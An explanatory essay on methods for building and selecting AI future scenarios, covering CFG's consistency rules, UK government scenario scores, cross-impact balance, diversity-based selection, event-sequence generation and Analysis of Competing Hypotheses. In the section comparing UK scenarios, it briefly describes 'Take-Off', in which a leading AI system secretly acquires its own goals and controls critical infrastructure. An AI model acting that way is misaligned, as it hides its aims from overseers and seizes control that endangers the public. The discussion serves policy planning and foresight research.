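| Escalating rivalry | The US and China have both launched huge state-backed projects to win an AI race |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on advanced AI |

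CFG then ruled out four combinations:

- no scalable alignment and no automated research;
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US margin, without a safety agreement;
- open weights and no guardrails;
- escalating rivalry without automated research.

The drivers fall into groups that share no rules, so the total number of remaining configurations is the product of the number of combinations left in each group. Adding up what each rule removes would overcount the removals, because some configurations break several rules.

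| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment, rivalry | 8 | 5 |
| Front-runner, US margin, agreement | 8 | 7 |
| Open weights, guardrails | 4 | 3 |
| Useful agents | 2 | 2 |
| **All nine drivers (product)** | **512** | **210** |

In the first group, if research is automated, the other two drivers can take any value, which gives four combinations. If it isn't, there must be alignment and no rivalry, which gives a fifth. In the second group, the rule excludes one combination of three values, and a table of pairs could not have expressed that rule.

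Unlike the other rules, the open-weights rule reflects CFG's wish to concentrate on futures in which people misuse powerful open models, as these matter more to policymakers. CFG left out open models without large-scale misuse, but explained that this was "not because it is unlikely". Without this rule, there would be 5 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 280 configurations.

The printed rule also appears to contain a mistake. It excludes open weights *without* sufficient guardrails, which are the misuse futures CFG wanted to keep. To match the explanation, it should exclude open weights *with* sufficient guardrails. Correcting it would replace 70 of the 210 configurations with 70 others, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

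The front-runner rule has a similar problem. CFG defines a narrow US margin as a lead of less than a year, but its explanation describes it as a lead of at least a year. The rule makes sense only under the definition, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone cannot be less than a year ahead of China. But neither the rule nor the definition clearly covers a Chinese company that is a year ahead of everyone.

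CFG excluded futures with neither alignment nor automated research because it thinks alignment matters less if AI cannot speed up its own development. This is another judgement about relevance, and it means that in all 42 remaining configurations without automated research, someone has found a way to align AI systems too advanced for people to supervise. Leaving alignment unspecified in those futures would have produced the same number of configurations without implying that slow progress solves alignment.

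The last rule depends on CFG's doubt that the US and China would enter an all-out AI race before AI could accelerate AI research. But the two countries might start one earlier because they expect AI to gain that ability soon.

CFG next grouped the 210 configurations into about ten narratives. Its team merged configurations when they judged that changing a driver would not alter the policy implications. Twenty outside experts then commented on the narratives. The consistency test did not determine the final set, and some of the published endings came from the expert stage or later. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested a long standoff, so it wrote both endings. It also changed an ending of its "Take-off" scenario after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models.

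### Why the survivors cannot be counted as probabilities

Automated research is true in half of the 512 original configurations and in 168 of the 210 that remain after the exclusions, or 80%. The share rose because two of the rules removed only futures without automated research, not because of any evidence that AI will automate AI research. If CFG had allowed an arms race without automated research, the share would be 67%.

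Open weights appear in a third of the remaining configurations. The share would be half if CFG had not removed some open-weights futures to keep its set manageable, even though it said they were not unlikely.

A share of configurations equals a probability only if every configuration is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that. One configuration may describe a future close to the present, while another would require five unexpected developments. The share also depends on how finely the analysts divide a driver. If they split "no automated research" into "stalled" and "slow", futures without automated research would fill more of the table. Support theory describes a similar effect, in which naming three ways to stall makes a stall seem more likely.

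The overall survival rate is no better as a guide. CFG kept 41% of its configurations (210 of 512), and GO-Science, which used different drivers and experts, by coincidence also kept 41% of its first set (13 of 32).

### How the UK government built its sets

GO-Science wrote that first set in 2023, initially for the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes a process involving more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. They began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five drivers: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. Each driver had two extreme values, giving 2⁵ = 32 configurations. Pairwise tests removed implausible or incoherent configurations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for those they considered diverse and interesting enough, and GO-Science developed five into full scenarios.

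Using only extremes made the comparison manageable, but GO-Science called it "unrealistically binary". The finished scenarios use a scale from 1 to 5 and include middle values, such as the 3 that "AI 'Wild West'" scores for both capability and use. The writers could not tell from a test of the extremes whether those middle values were consistent with the rest, so they had to judge that themselves.

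GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario. It wanted civil servants to test policies against the scenarios, so it assumed no new action by the UK government, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. The choice is reasonable for testing policies, but it limits the set's other uses. For example, international cooperation scores no higher than 3 out of 5 in any of the five scenarios, and a reader who did not know that favourable scenarios had been left out could easily conclude that the experts thought high cooperation impossible.

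The set published in June 2026 is more balanced. GO-Science kept the method but used six drivers: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each is scored on a five-point scale. The ends of the scales are relative to the present, so even a capability score of 1 means AI systems much better than those of 2026. The scores can in principle be combined in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways, and a full consistency table would have 375 pairs of scores.

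After peer review, GO-Science separated labour displacement from the driver for AI use, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The change makes it easier to describe a future in which AI is widespread and most people still have work. One of the new scenarios, "Augmented Growth", is close to that. People stay involved in most tasks, the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards. GO-Science added it to give a fairer picture of the opportunities as well as the risks. That is a good reason to include a scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is more plausible than one left out.

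The five scenarios still omit an important combination, high capability with low adoption, which the six drivers could represent with a 5 for capability and a 1 for adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that laws, habits or organisations could get in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect very nearly this combination. Writing down the scores makes such a gap much easier to notice than it would be in five long narratives.

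### Cross-impact balance

A consistency table shows whether two values can occur together, but not whether one causes or prevents the other. For example, it might correctly mark fast AI progress and light regulation as compatible, even if fast progress would soon lead to strict rules. *Cross-impact balance* takes such influences into account. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of electricity markets and published the method in 2006.

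The analysts ask experts how strongly each value of one driver promotes or hinders each value of another, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The influence can differ in the two directions. For any configuration, the analysts then add up all the influences on each value. In the notation of Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, the score of value *l* of driver *j* is

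θⱼₗ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where zᵢ is the value that driver *i* has in the configuration, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is its influence on value *l* of driver *j*. The configuration is consistent if, for every driver, the value it contains scores at least as high as any alternative. In other words, the rest of the world does not push any driver towards a different value.

An invented example has three drivers with two values each. The table gives each influence on fast progress, high investment and strict rules. The influence on each opposite value is the same number with the opposite sign.

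| Influence of | On fast progress | On high investment | On strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −1 |
| High investment | +2 | – | −1 |
| Low investment | −2 | – | 0 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | – |
| Light rules | +1 | +1 | – |

One possible configuration combines fast progress, high investment and light rules. Fast progress scores 2 + 1 = 3, against −3 for slow progress, so it is stable. High investment also scores 3. But strict rules score 2 − 1 = 1 and light rules score −1, so light rules are unstable and the configuration is inconsistent. If the rules become strict, fast progress and high investment each drop to 1 but remain stable. Strict rules also score 1, so all three are stable.

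Only two of the eight configurations pass the consistency test. One of them combines slow progress, low investment and light rules, because AI is too disappointing to prompt stricter regulation. Fast progress with low investment fails because fast progress would attract investment, while low investment would slow progress.

Changing a single number in the table can change which scenarios are consistent. High investment hinders strict rules slightly (−1), perhaps because rich companies lobby against them. If an expert thinks the companies are more influential and changes the score to −2, strict and light rules tie in the fast-progress world and both versions are consistent. At −3, only the version with light rules is consistent. So a disagreement about lobbying can determine whether the set includes a lightly regulated boom.

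Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence each other's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the remaining three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Such indirect effects are hard to work out without a calculation. Weimer-Jehle says that ten drivers have 90 possible influences on each other, about half of which usually matter.

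Analysts can also start from an inconsistent configuration and keep changing its unstable values until it becomes consistent. In the five-person example, one starting point takes five steps to get there. Others may cycle without ever settling. The number of starting points that lead to each outcome depends on the rule for making changes, so it is a poor guide to probability. In the invented AI example, if all unstable drivers change at once, two starting points end in the fast world, two in the slow world and four in a cycle between fast progress with low investment and slow progress with high investment. If only the most unstable driver changes each time, there is no cycle, and four starting points end in each world. Weimer-Jehle proves that the rule does not affect which configurations are consistent, so the list of consistent configurations is a safer result than the counts.

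Adding up the influences also assumes that each works the same way whatever else is happening. But a treaty, for example, might slow AI progress only if countries can check compliance. Weimer-Jehle shows that extra drivers can represent such conditions, and that the method could in principle reproduce any system with a finite number of states. Adding these drivers may make the matrix much larger.

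*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) partly addresses the dependence on single numbers. Its matrix covers 2025 to 2050 and has 15 drivers with three values each, which gives more than 14 million possible configurations. AI-simulated experts supply the 1,890 judgements it requires. The analysis attaches a level of confidence to the judgements and draws a slightly different matrix for each run, so that planners can see which scenarios keep appearing. It also adds sudden shocks. Varying the matrix deals well with random errors in the scores, but it would not help if the simulated experts all shared a mistaken belief, because every run would then contain it.

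None of CFG, GO-Science and the OECD reports using cross-impact balance for its AI scenarios. The method would suit AI, where capability, investment and regulation clearly affect each other, but scenario builders should not exclude a future solely because it fails this test. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to find possible stable futures, and some of the most dangerous situations may be unstable. For example, fast AI progress under light regulation might last only three years before governments react, but the whole intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* takes less time than that.

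### Order of events and missing drivers

A configuration lists facts about the future but doesn't specify the order in which they happen. Suppose one includes both automated research and an international safety agreement. If the agreement comes first, governments can decide how the automation should happen, but if automation comes first, they may be negotiating with a company already too far ahead to need them. Five events can happen in 120 different orders, all of which share the same entry in the table.

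CFG dealt with the order of events afterwards, by writing each scenario year by year and giving related scenarios the same opening until some event separated them. The OECD's four paths leave out changes of pace, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. The steps in a cross-impact calculation lead towards consistency and have no dates, so they are not a history. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) adapts the method to several periods, which makes it better suited to questions of timing.

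None of the methods can combine drivers that nobody has listed, and analysts sometimes remove drivers when they tidy the list. CFG removed a shortage of training data, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan from its main drivers because they are "upstream", meaning that they affect the future mostly through other drivers. That avoids counting the same cause twice. But a world where AI has run out of data can then have the same values for all nine main drivers as one where investors have run out of money, even though a new invention might restart progress in the first and cheap credit might do so in the second. CFG included upstream causes again when it wrote the stories. "Plateau" begins with a shortage of data, and an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips in "Hot War".

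Other drivers are missing because of whom CFG consulted. It excluded people with direct ties to industry from its expert group to protect the group's independence from commercial interests. This was reasonable, but employees of AI companies are the people most likely to know about a technical obstacle or breakthrough that is not yet public. CFG could have reduced the risk of missing such developments by interviewing these employees separately about possible drivers, without giving them a say in which scenarios to keep.

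## Picking a few scenarios that differ as much as possible

CFG had 210 configurations left after exclusions but published only five scenarios, and GO-Science had experts vote on a shortlist of 13 for its first set. A set short enough to read in an afternoon leaves out nearly all possible futures, so including two scenarios that are almost the same is wasteful. Scenario builders can avoid this by measuring how different the candidates are from each other and keeping the ones that differ most.

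### Distance and the selection rule

The simplest distance between two configurations, *x* and *y*, adds up their differences driver by driver:

d(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of driver *i* and the weight wᵢ reflects how much that driver matters. If every driver is true or false, as in CFG's set, and every weight is 1, the distance is the number of drivers on which the two configurations disagree.

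A builder who wants *k* scenarios can then choose the set S of *k* configurations whose closest pair is as far apart as possible:

maximise, over all sets S of size k, the smallest d(x, y) between any two members of S.

The average distance would be a worse guide, because duplicates can raise it. Suppose four scenarios differ on a single driver with values from 1 to 5. The values 1, 1, 5 and 5 are 2.67 apart on average, compared with 2.33 for 1, 2, 4 and 5, even though the first set contains only two different futures.

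Comparing all the possible sets quickly becomes impractical. The six drivers in GO-Science's 2026 set allow 15,625 combinations of scores, which make about 8 × 10¹⁸ different sets of five. A *greedy algorithm* builds up one set step by step instead:

1. Start with any configuration.
2. For each remaining configuration, find the distance to the nearest one already in the set.
3. Add the configuration for which this distance is largest.
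4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has *k* members.

The greedy set may not be the best set, but its closest pair is always at least half as far apart as the closest pair in the best set. Let D be the distance between the closest pair in the best set. No configuration can be less than D/2 from two members of the best set, because those two would then be less than D from each other. So while the greedy set has fewer members than the best set, at least one member of the best set is D/2 or more from everything chosen so far, and the algorithm will add either that configuration or another at least as far away.

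### How far apart the UK's scenarios are

In the 2026 set, GO-Science gives each scenario a score from 1 to 5 on each driver:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
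| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With equal weights, the distance between Slow Burn and Open Frontier is 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. The same sum for every pair gives:

| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| **Open Frontier** | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Augmented Growth** | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| **Transformation Economy** | – | – | – | 8 |

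The scenarios in the UK's set are 11.6 apart on average, out of a possible 24. Two random combinations of scores would be 9.6 apart on average, so the UK's set is more spread out than a random one.

Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair. In both, American companies dominate, AI spreads quickly, many people lose their jobs and governments hardly cooperate. But in Transformation Economy AI systems generally do what their operators want, while in Take-Off the leading system has secretly acquired goals of its own and controls critical infrastructure. People who work on AI safety would find it odd to call these the two most similar futures. If security is given double weight, they are 11 apart, and the closest pair becomes Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, at 10. Since the weights can change which pair is closest, builders should choose the weights before they see the distances,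 and publish those weights.

The five scenarios also show how the greedy algorithm can miss a better set. Suppose a department has time for only three and starts with Slow Burn. The algorithm adds Take-Off, which is 17 away, and then either Open Frontier or Augmented Growth, both of which are only 9 from Slow Burn. A better choice is Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, whose closest pairs are 12 apart. The algorithm finds this set if it starts with Augmented Growth, so it is worth trying every starting point and keeping the best result.

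The set of scenarios also has some large gaps. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it has low scores for security, access and cooperation. If a policy fails in Take-Off, civil servants can't tell whether the cause is very capable AI or AI that nobody controls, because no scenario has the first without the second. Open Frontier is the only scenario with an access score above 3, but its capability score is 1, so no scenario covers very capable AI that anyone can obtain.

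The set also lacks high capability with low adoption, as noted earlier. GO-Science adds that tight limits on access could produce this combination, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. Here are two ways to fill the gap:

- *Unused ability.* Everything is as in Slow Burn, except that capability is 5. The scores are 5, 3, 4, 1, 1, 3.
- *Lockdown.* Governments agree to keep powerful but unreliable systems inside a few laboratories. The scores are 5, 1, 2, 1, 1, 5.

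Lockdown is at a distance of at least 10 from every scenario in the set, so the selection rule would favour it. Unused ability is only 4 from Slow Burn, so the rule would leave it out, although it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. With equal weights, the rule favours futures that are unusual in several ways over those that change one important thing. Tripling the weight on capability would increase the distance between unused ability and Slow Burn to 12.

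### Relevance as well as diversity

A planner may need only some kinds of difference. Suppose a department is designing a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. It could first keep the scenarios that score at least 3 for labour displacement, which are Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If it has room for only two, it should keep Open Frontier and either of the others, because Open Frontier is 12 away from each of them and they are only 8 apart.

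*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) develops a more formal version for computer simulations, which can produce thousands of scenarios. The researchers looked for a small, diverse set that included the conditions under which proposed policies fail, and applied the method to infrastructure in three African river basins.

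Does this kind of selection lead to better policies? Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, tested it on a fictional town that profits from polluting a lake but may damage it irreversibly. They simulated 2,500 scenarios and kept the 206 that were in the worse half on all four outcomes: pollution, income, the stability of policy and the share of years in which the lake stayed below its tipping point. They then compared more than 72 million groups of four, using a measure of diversity that Carlsen and others had proposed:

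D = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × average distance.

They set *w* to 0.5. The same formula gives the UK's set a diversity of 9.8.

Eker and Kwakkel searched for good pollution policies in each of the four selected scenarios and tested them in 1,000 simulated futures. These policies were more varied than those they found by planning for a single reference scenario, and many were more robust. But planning for four random scenarios worked about as well. On one test of robustness, each approach produced one policy in the better half on all four objectives, and on another test each produced two. The selected scenarios had a higher success rate because they yielded 37 policies in total, against 53 for the random ones, but one or two successes are too few to prove much.

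This result comes from one random draw in one simple model, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from using several scenarios, however they are chosen. Random selection may also have done well partly because Eker and Kwakkel had spread their simulations evenly over the whole range of uncertainty. People who write scenarios from intuition may cover less of that range. Carlsen and his co-authors found that existing storylines for climate research were less diverse than they could have been. In 2024, Carlsen and Talebian measured the diversity of six global scenario sets and found it relatively good, but warned that adding scenarios to cover more futures can also make a set more repetitive.

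### Very different plans at nearly the same cost

Energy planners have a related problem. Their computer models usually look for the cheapest mix of technologies that meets demand, and return only that mix, although another might cost barely more and look completely different. *Modelling to generate alternatives* searches for these other mixes. The technique comes from operations research, and DeCarolis (2011), in *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking*, proposed it for energy models. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019), in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)*, added it to an open-source model of US electricity and light vehicles from 2015 to 2050. The basic method has four steps:

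1. Find the cheapest system and call its cost *f\**.
2. Choose a margin ε, such as 10%, and accept any system that costs at most (1 + ε) × *f\**.
3. Among the acceptable systems, find the one that makes least use of the technologies in the earlier solutions. In symbols, minimise Σ xₖ over all *k* in K, where xₖ is the amount of technology *k* and K contains every technology used so far.
4. Add any new technologies to K and repeat until the solutions stop changing much.

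Suppose a country needs 10 units of electricity, and wind costs 10 per unit and nuclear power 11. The cheapest system is all wind and costs 100. With a margin of 5%, the search finds a system that is half nuclear and costs 105. With a margin of 10%, it finds one with no wind at all, for 110. The country could therefore avoid building wind farms by paying 10% more, but a planner who saw only the cheapest system wouldn't know that. This matters if voters object to wind farms or nuclear power for reasons the model leaves out.

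Real models give similar results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found two ways for the United States to reach net-zero emissions at close to the lowest cost. One cuts emissions from electricity further and removes more carbon dioxide from the air, while the other uses more electricity and captures more carbon dioxide at its source. The researchers chose these two to represent clusters of many solutions, but cautioned that the choice can be biased if the search misses part of the range of solutions.

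The four-step search usually finds only a few alternatives and may well miss others. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) instead maps the whole range of systems that cost nearly as little as the cheapest, and samples 500,000 of them evenly. It also describes an earlier study that used a rule much like the selection rule above, drawing 500 systems at random and keeping the few that were furthest apart. According to *ORACLE* (2025), most methods still can't guarantee that they cover the range. Its method approximates the range to a chosen accuracy before taking any samples. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps the range for fuel imports, with a margin of 10%.

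These newer methods work on problems where any mixture of two acceptable systems is also acceptable. That condition is reasonable for wind and nuclear power but not for many AI drivers, since a future halfway between a treaty and no treaty may make no sense.

The basic idea is easier to transfer. A scenario builder could find the configuration with the highest consistency score, set a minimum score slightly below it, and then look for the configuration that differs most from the first while still meeting that minimum. But energy planners choose what to build, so an alternative that costs only slightly more is worth considering. Nobody chooses whether AI research will hit a bottleneck, and two futures with similar consistency scores may have very different probabilities.

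### Polyscene: one scenario for each ending

The distances above measure how futures differ on a single date, but not how the world got there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates whole sequences of events. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what each one requires and what it changes. The analyst also sets an *event budget*, the largest number of events a story may contain. The program then finds every ending reachable within the budget and returns one story for each.

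Two futures count as different only if they end with different values for the analyst's drivers. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of the oil company Shell's 1972 scenarios. The two drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. When each scenario is limited to three events, their program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. A third ending, war with a divided cartel, takes four events. The war can come before or after the split, but the program keeps only one version because both end the same way.

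The program also rejects stories in which someone acts without a motive, an outside event has no consequences, or nothing that matters to the client changes. It leaves out the ending the client already expects. A difference on one driver is enough for a separate scenario, because the program does not maximise the distance between scenarios.

Abdelwahed and colleagues first tested the program on wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a budget of five events, the program reached eight combinations, which involved five pairs:

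| Pair at war in at least one scenario | Fought by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes, from February 2022 |
| Iran and Israel | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 |
| Iran and the United States | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Iran and Ukraine | No |
| Russia and the United States | No |

None of the other ten pairs fought. Five random pairs would include all three real wars only about 2% of the time, but beating random selection is too easy a standard. The starting data, taken from a week of news, already listed Iran as hostile to Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and hostile pairs need fewer events to reach war. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published the model after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced which countries and events they included. They offer the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test.

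The stories are less accurate than the list of wars. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States fight, Iran attacks first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired missiles at an American base. This difference doesn't count under the program's rule because the ending is the same. None of the eight scenarios combines the war in Ukraine with a war involving Iran, although both were under way in June 2025. A budget of seven events adds a scenario in which Russia is at war with Ukraine and Iran with the United States.

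A low limit on events can make some countries look misleadingly safe. China fights no wars in this set of scenarios because any such war would take more than five events in this model, but that doesn't make one unlikely.

The second test covered four shipping routes: the Suez and Panama canals, Baltimore's port and the Strait of Hormuz. The drivers were whether the route was closed, whether ships had diverted and whether a manufacturer had stopped a production line. For each route the program found one ending with a closure but no diversion, one with a diversion but no closure, and one with both. These are all the combinations of the first two drivers except the one with neither, so any closure or diversion was bound to match one of them. The matches are therefore weak evidence.

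The scenarios often had the wrong causes. Attacks led container ships to begin avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023, but in the matching scenario they divert because something blocks the Suez Canal. In Panama, drought led the shipping company Maersk to move some cargo by rail. The model had no railway, so it sent the ships around South America. Baltimore was a better match, with a blocked port followed by diversions to other ports. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not count the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021, because they had used it to set the model's thresholds. Nothing in the period matched the scenarios for Hormuz.

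The program missed the most serious consequence for manufacturers. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because the Red Sea diversions had delayed their supplies. In the model, a stoppage first requires six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock), which exceeds the budget of five. Even a budget of seven adds no new ending for Suez. The model makes a stoppage look more remote than it was because it treats each late delivery as a separate event, however long the delay.

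### Scenarios from language models

Building such a model by hand takes a lot of work, but a language model can draft scenarios without one. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that these drafts read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that invented facts make them less credible. The scenarios in a set also need to differ from one another, which is harder to judge from a single story.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses a language model for nearly every step that normally needs people. One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts on Germany's energy transition, who specialise in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the European context. The instructions tell them to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly, but they must settle on one answer to each question, and these answers determine the scenarios. A simulated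 panel of stakeholders then picks a preferred pathway, and another panel of experts turns it into numbers for energy models. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and let readers check how the panel reached each judgement, which is rarely possible with human workshops.

Having one model play all five experts may not produce much real disagreement. The experts have the same training, so they probably share many assumptions, and the need for consensus removes minority views before the scenarios are calculated. Human panels also lose minority views this way, but their members bring different experience. The project's design allows different AI models to play the experts, which might help if the models make different mistakes. No human panel did the same task for comparison, so it is unknown which kind of panel would have produced more varied scenarios.

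*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a 2024 study in which help from a language model made people's forecasts 23% more accurate without making them less diverse. But those people were still making their own forecasts. Someone who asks a model for five complete scenarios leaves much more of the work to it, and may get five that share the same unstated assumption.

The UK's scoring system could be used to test directly whether language models write more similar scenarios than people do. People and models would each write several sets of five scenarios for 2030, and judges who did not know who had written them would score each scenario on the six drivers. If the distances between scenarios were usually smaller in the models' sets, the models' scenarios would be more alike, at least on those drivers. The judges would also have to check each scenario for contradictions, because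 a writer can easily increase the distances by combining extreme values that make no sense together.

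## Organised disagreement in intelligence analysis

A scenario set can look varied and still rest on an assumption that all its writers share. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with analysts who read the same reports and trust the same colleagues, so they have tried several ways to make people argue against the prevailing view. An analyst can follow some of these procedures alone, but others need people or teams who disagree, and then a lot depends on who picks them.

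### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), thought that analysts usually start with the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. They overlook that most of this evidence would support other explanations equally well. His 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes an eight-step remedy, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in a chapter of the same name.

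In step 1, a group of people with different backgrounds lists every hypothesis it can think of before judging any of them. Heuer advises keeping hypotheses that merely lack evidence and dropping only those that evidence contradicts. In step 2, the group lists the evidence, including its own assumptions and the absence of anything it would expect to see if a hypothesis were true. In step 3, it puts the hypotheses and evidence into a table.

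For AI, the hypotheses could be *scenario classes*, each containing all the futures that resemble one scenario more than any other in the set. In the invented example below, "explosion" stands for futures like *AI 2027*, "normal technology" for the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and "plateau" for a halt in progress caused by a lack of data. The scores follow a later version of ACH and run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

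| Evidence | Explosion | Normal technology | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AI agents still botch simple errands | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One company's research goes three times as fast with AI | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| A much larger training run brings only small gains | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The analysts fill in the table row by row, comparing all the hypotheses on one piece of evidence before moving to the next. In step 4, they reword unclear hypotheses and delete evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, such as the borrowing. In step 5, they add up only the negative scores in each column. Normal technology has −1, explosion −2 and plateau −3, so normal technology ranks first. Heuer gave little weight to the positive scores because anyone can compile a long list of evidence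 consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis.

In step 6, the analysts ask which items the ranking depends on. If the disappointing training run turned out to have a software fault, explosion would have no negative scores and move into first place. In step 7, they report how likely each hypothesis is, not just the most likely one. In step 8, they list *indicators*, future observations that would be more likely under some hypotheses than others.

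The borrowing does not change the probability of any class because it is equally likely in all of them. Suppose the analysts start with 100 equally likely futures, of which 20 are explosions, 50 are normal technology and 30 are plateaus, and companies borrow heavily in 90% of each. Once the borrowing has happened, 18, 45 and 27 of these futures remain, which is still 20%, 50% and 30% of the total. Heuer's own example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

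Counting negative scores misleads analysts when evidence fits every hypothesis but fits some better than others. Suppose AI agents botch simple errands in half of the explosions and in 90% of the other futures. These mistakes are consistent with every hypothesis, so the third row adds no negative score to any column. But once the analysts see the mistakes, 10, 45 and 27 futures remain, and the probability of an explosion falls from 20% to 12%. Heuer suggested that analysts could write such probabilities in the cells, which would solve the problem, but the usual versions of ACH add up inconsistencies.

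### Tests of the method

American and British government handbooks recommend ACH, but researchers rarely tested it until recently. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it. The others worked however they liked.

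All the analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 characteristics was among its members. If the characteristics are independent, there is a 46% chance that the man is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda. In the ACH group, 36% of analysts chose Conda, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from random guessing.

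Only 12% of the ACH group took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the others. ACH includes no guidance on these *base rates*, which change the answer here. An analyst who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the sizes would give Acanda 36% and Conda 33%, and so would choose Acanda, the smallest tribe. For AI, the equivalent base rate would be how often earlier technologies have transformed an economy within a few years. An analyst who lists only recent news about AI will leave that out.

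The ACH group didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. The experiment therefore shows what analysts do after half a day of training, and analysts who followed the method closely might do better or worse. The researchers also gave everyone the four hypotheses at the start. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, it is unlikely to help with messy real ones. This argument is less convincing for step 1, generating hypotheses, which is the step most like building a scenario set, because thinking of an explanation that others have missed is useful only when nobody has supplied the list.

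The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The man could belong to only one, but *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the probabilities added up to an average of 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the ACH group was much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the characteristics' actual value, compared with 0.17 for the other group.

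Statistical corrections helped more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. The adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it further, to 9.

That improvement is smaller than it looks. Someone who read none of the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical corrected analyst. Averaging random answers brings them close to 25% each, and in a simulation Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers about as much as that of real ones. The better evidence for averaging is that it improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random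 answers. Averaging the answers of just two or three people achieved most of the reduction in error.

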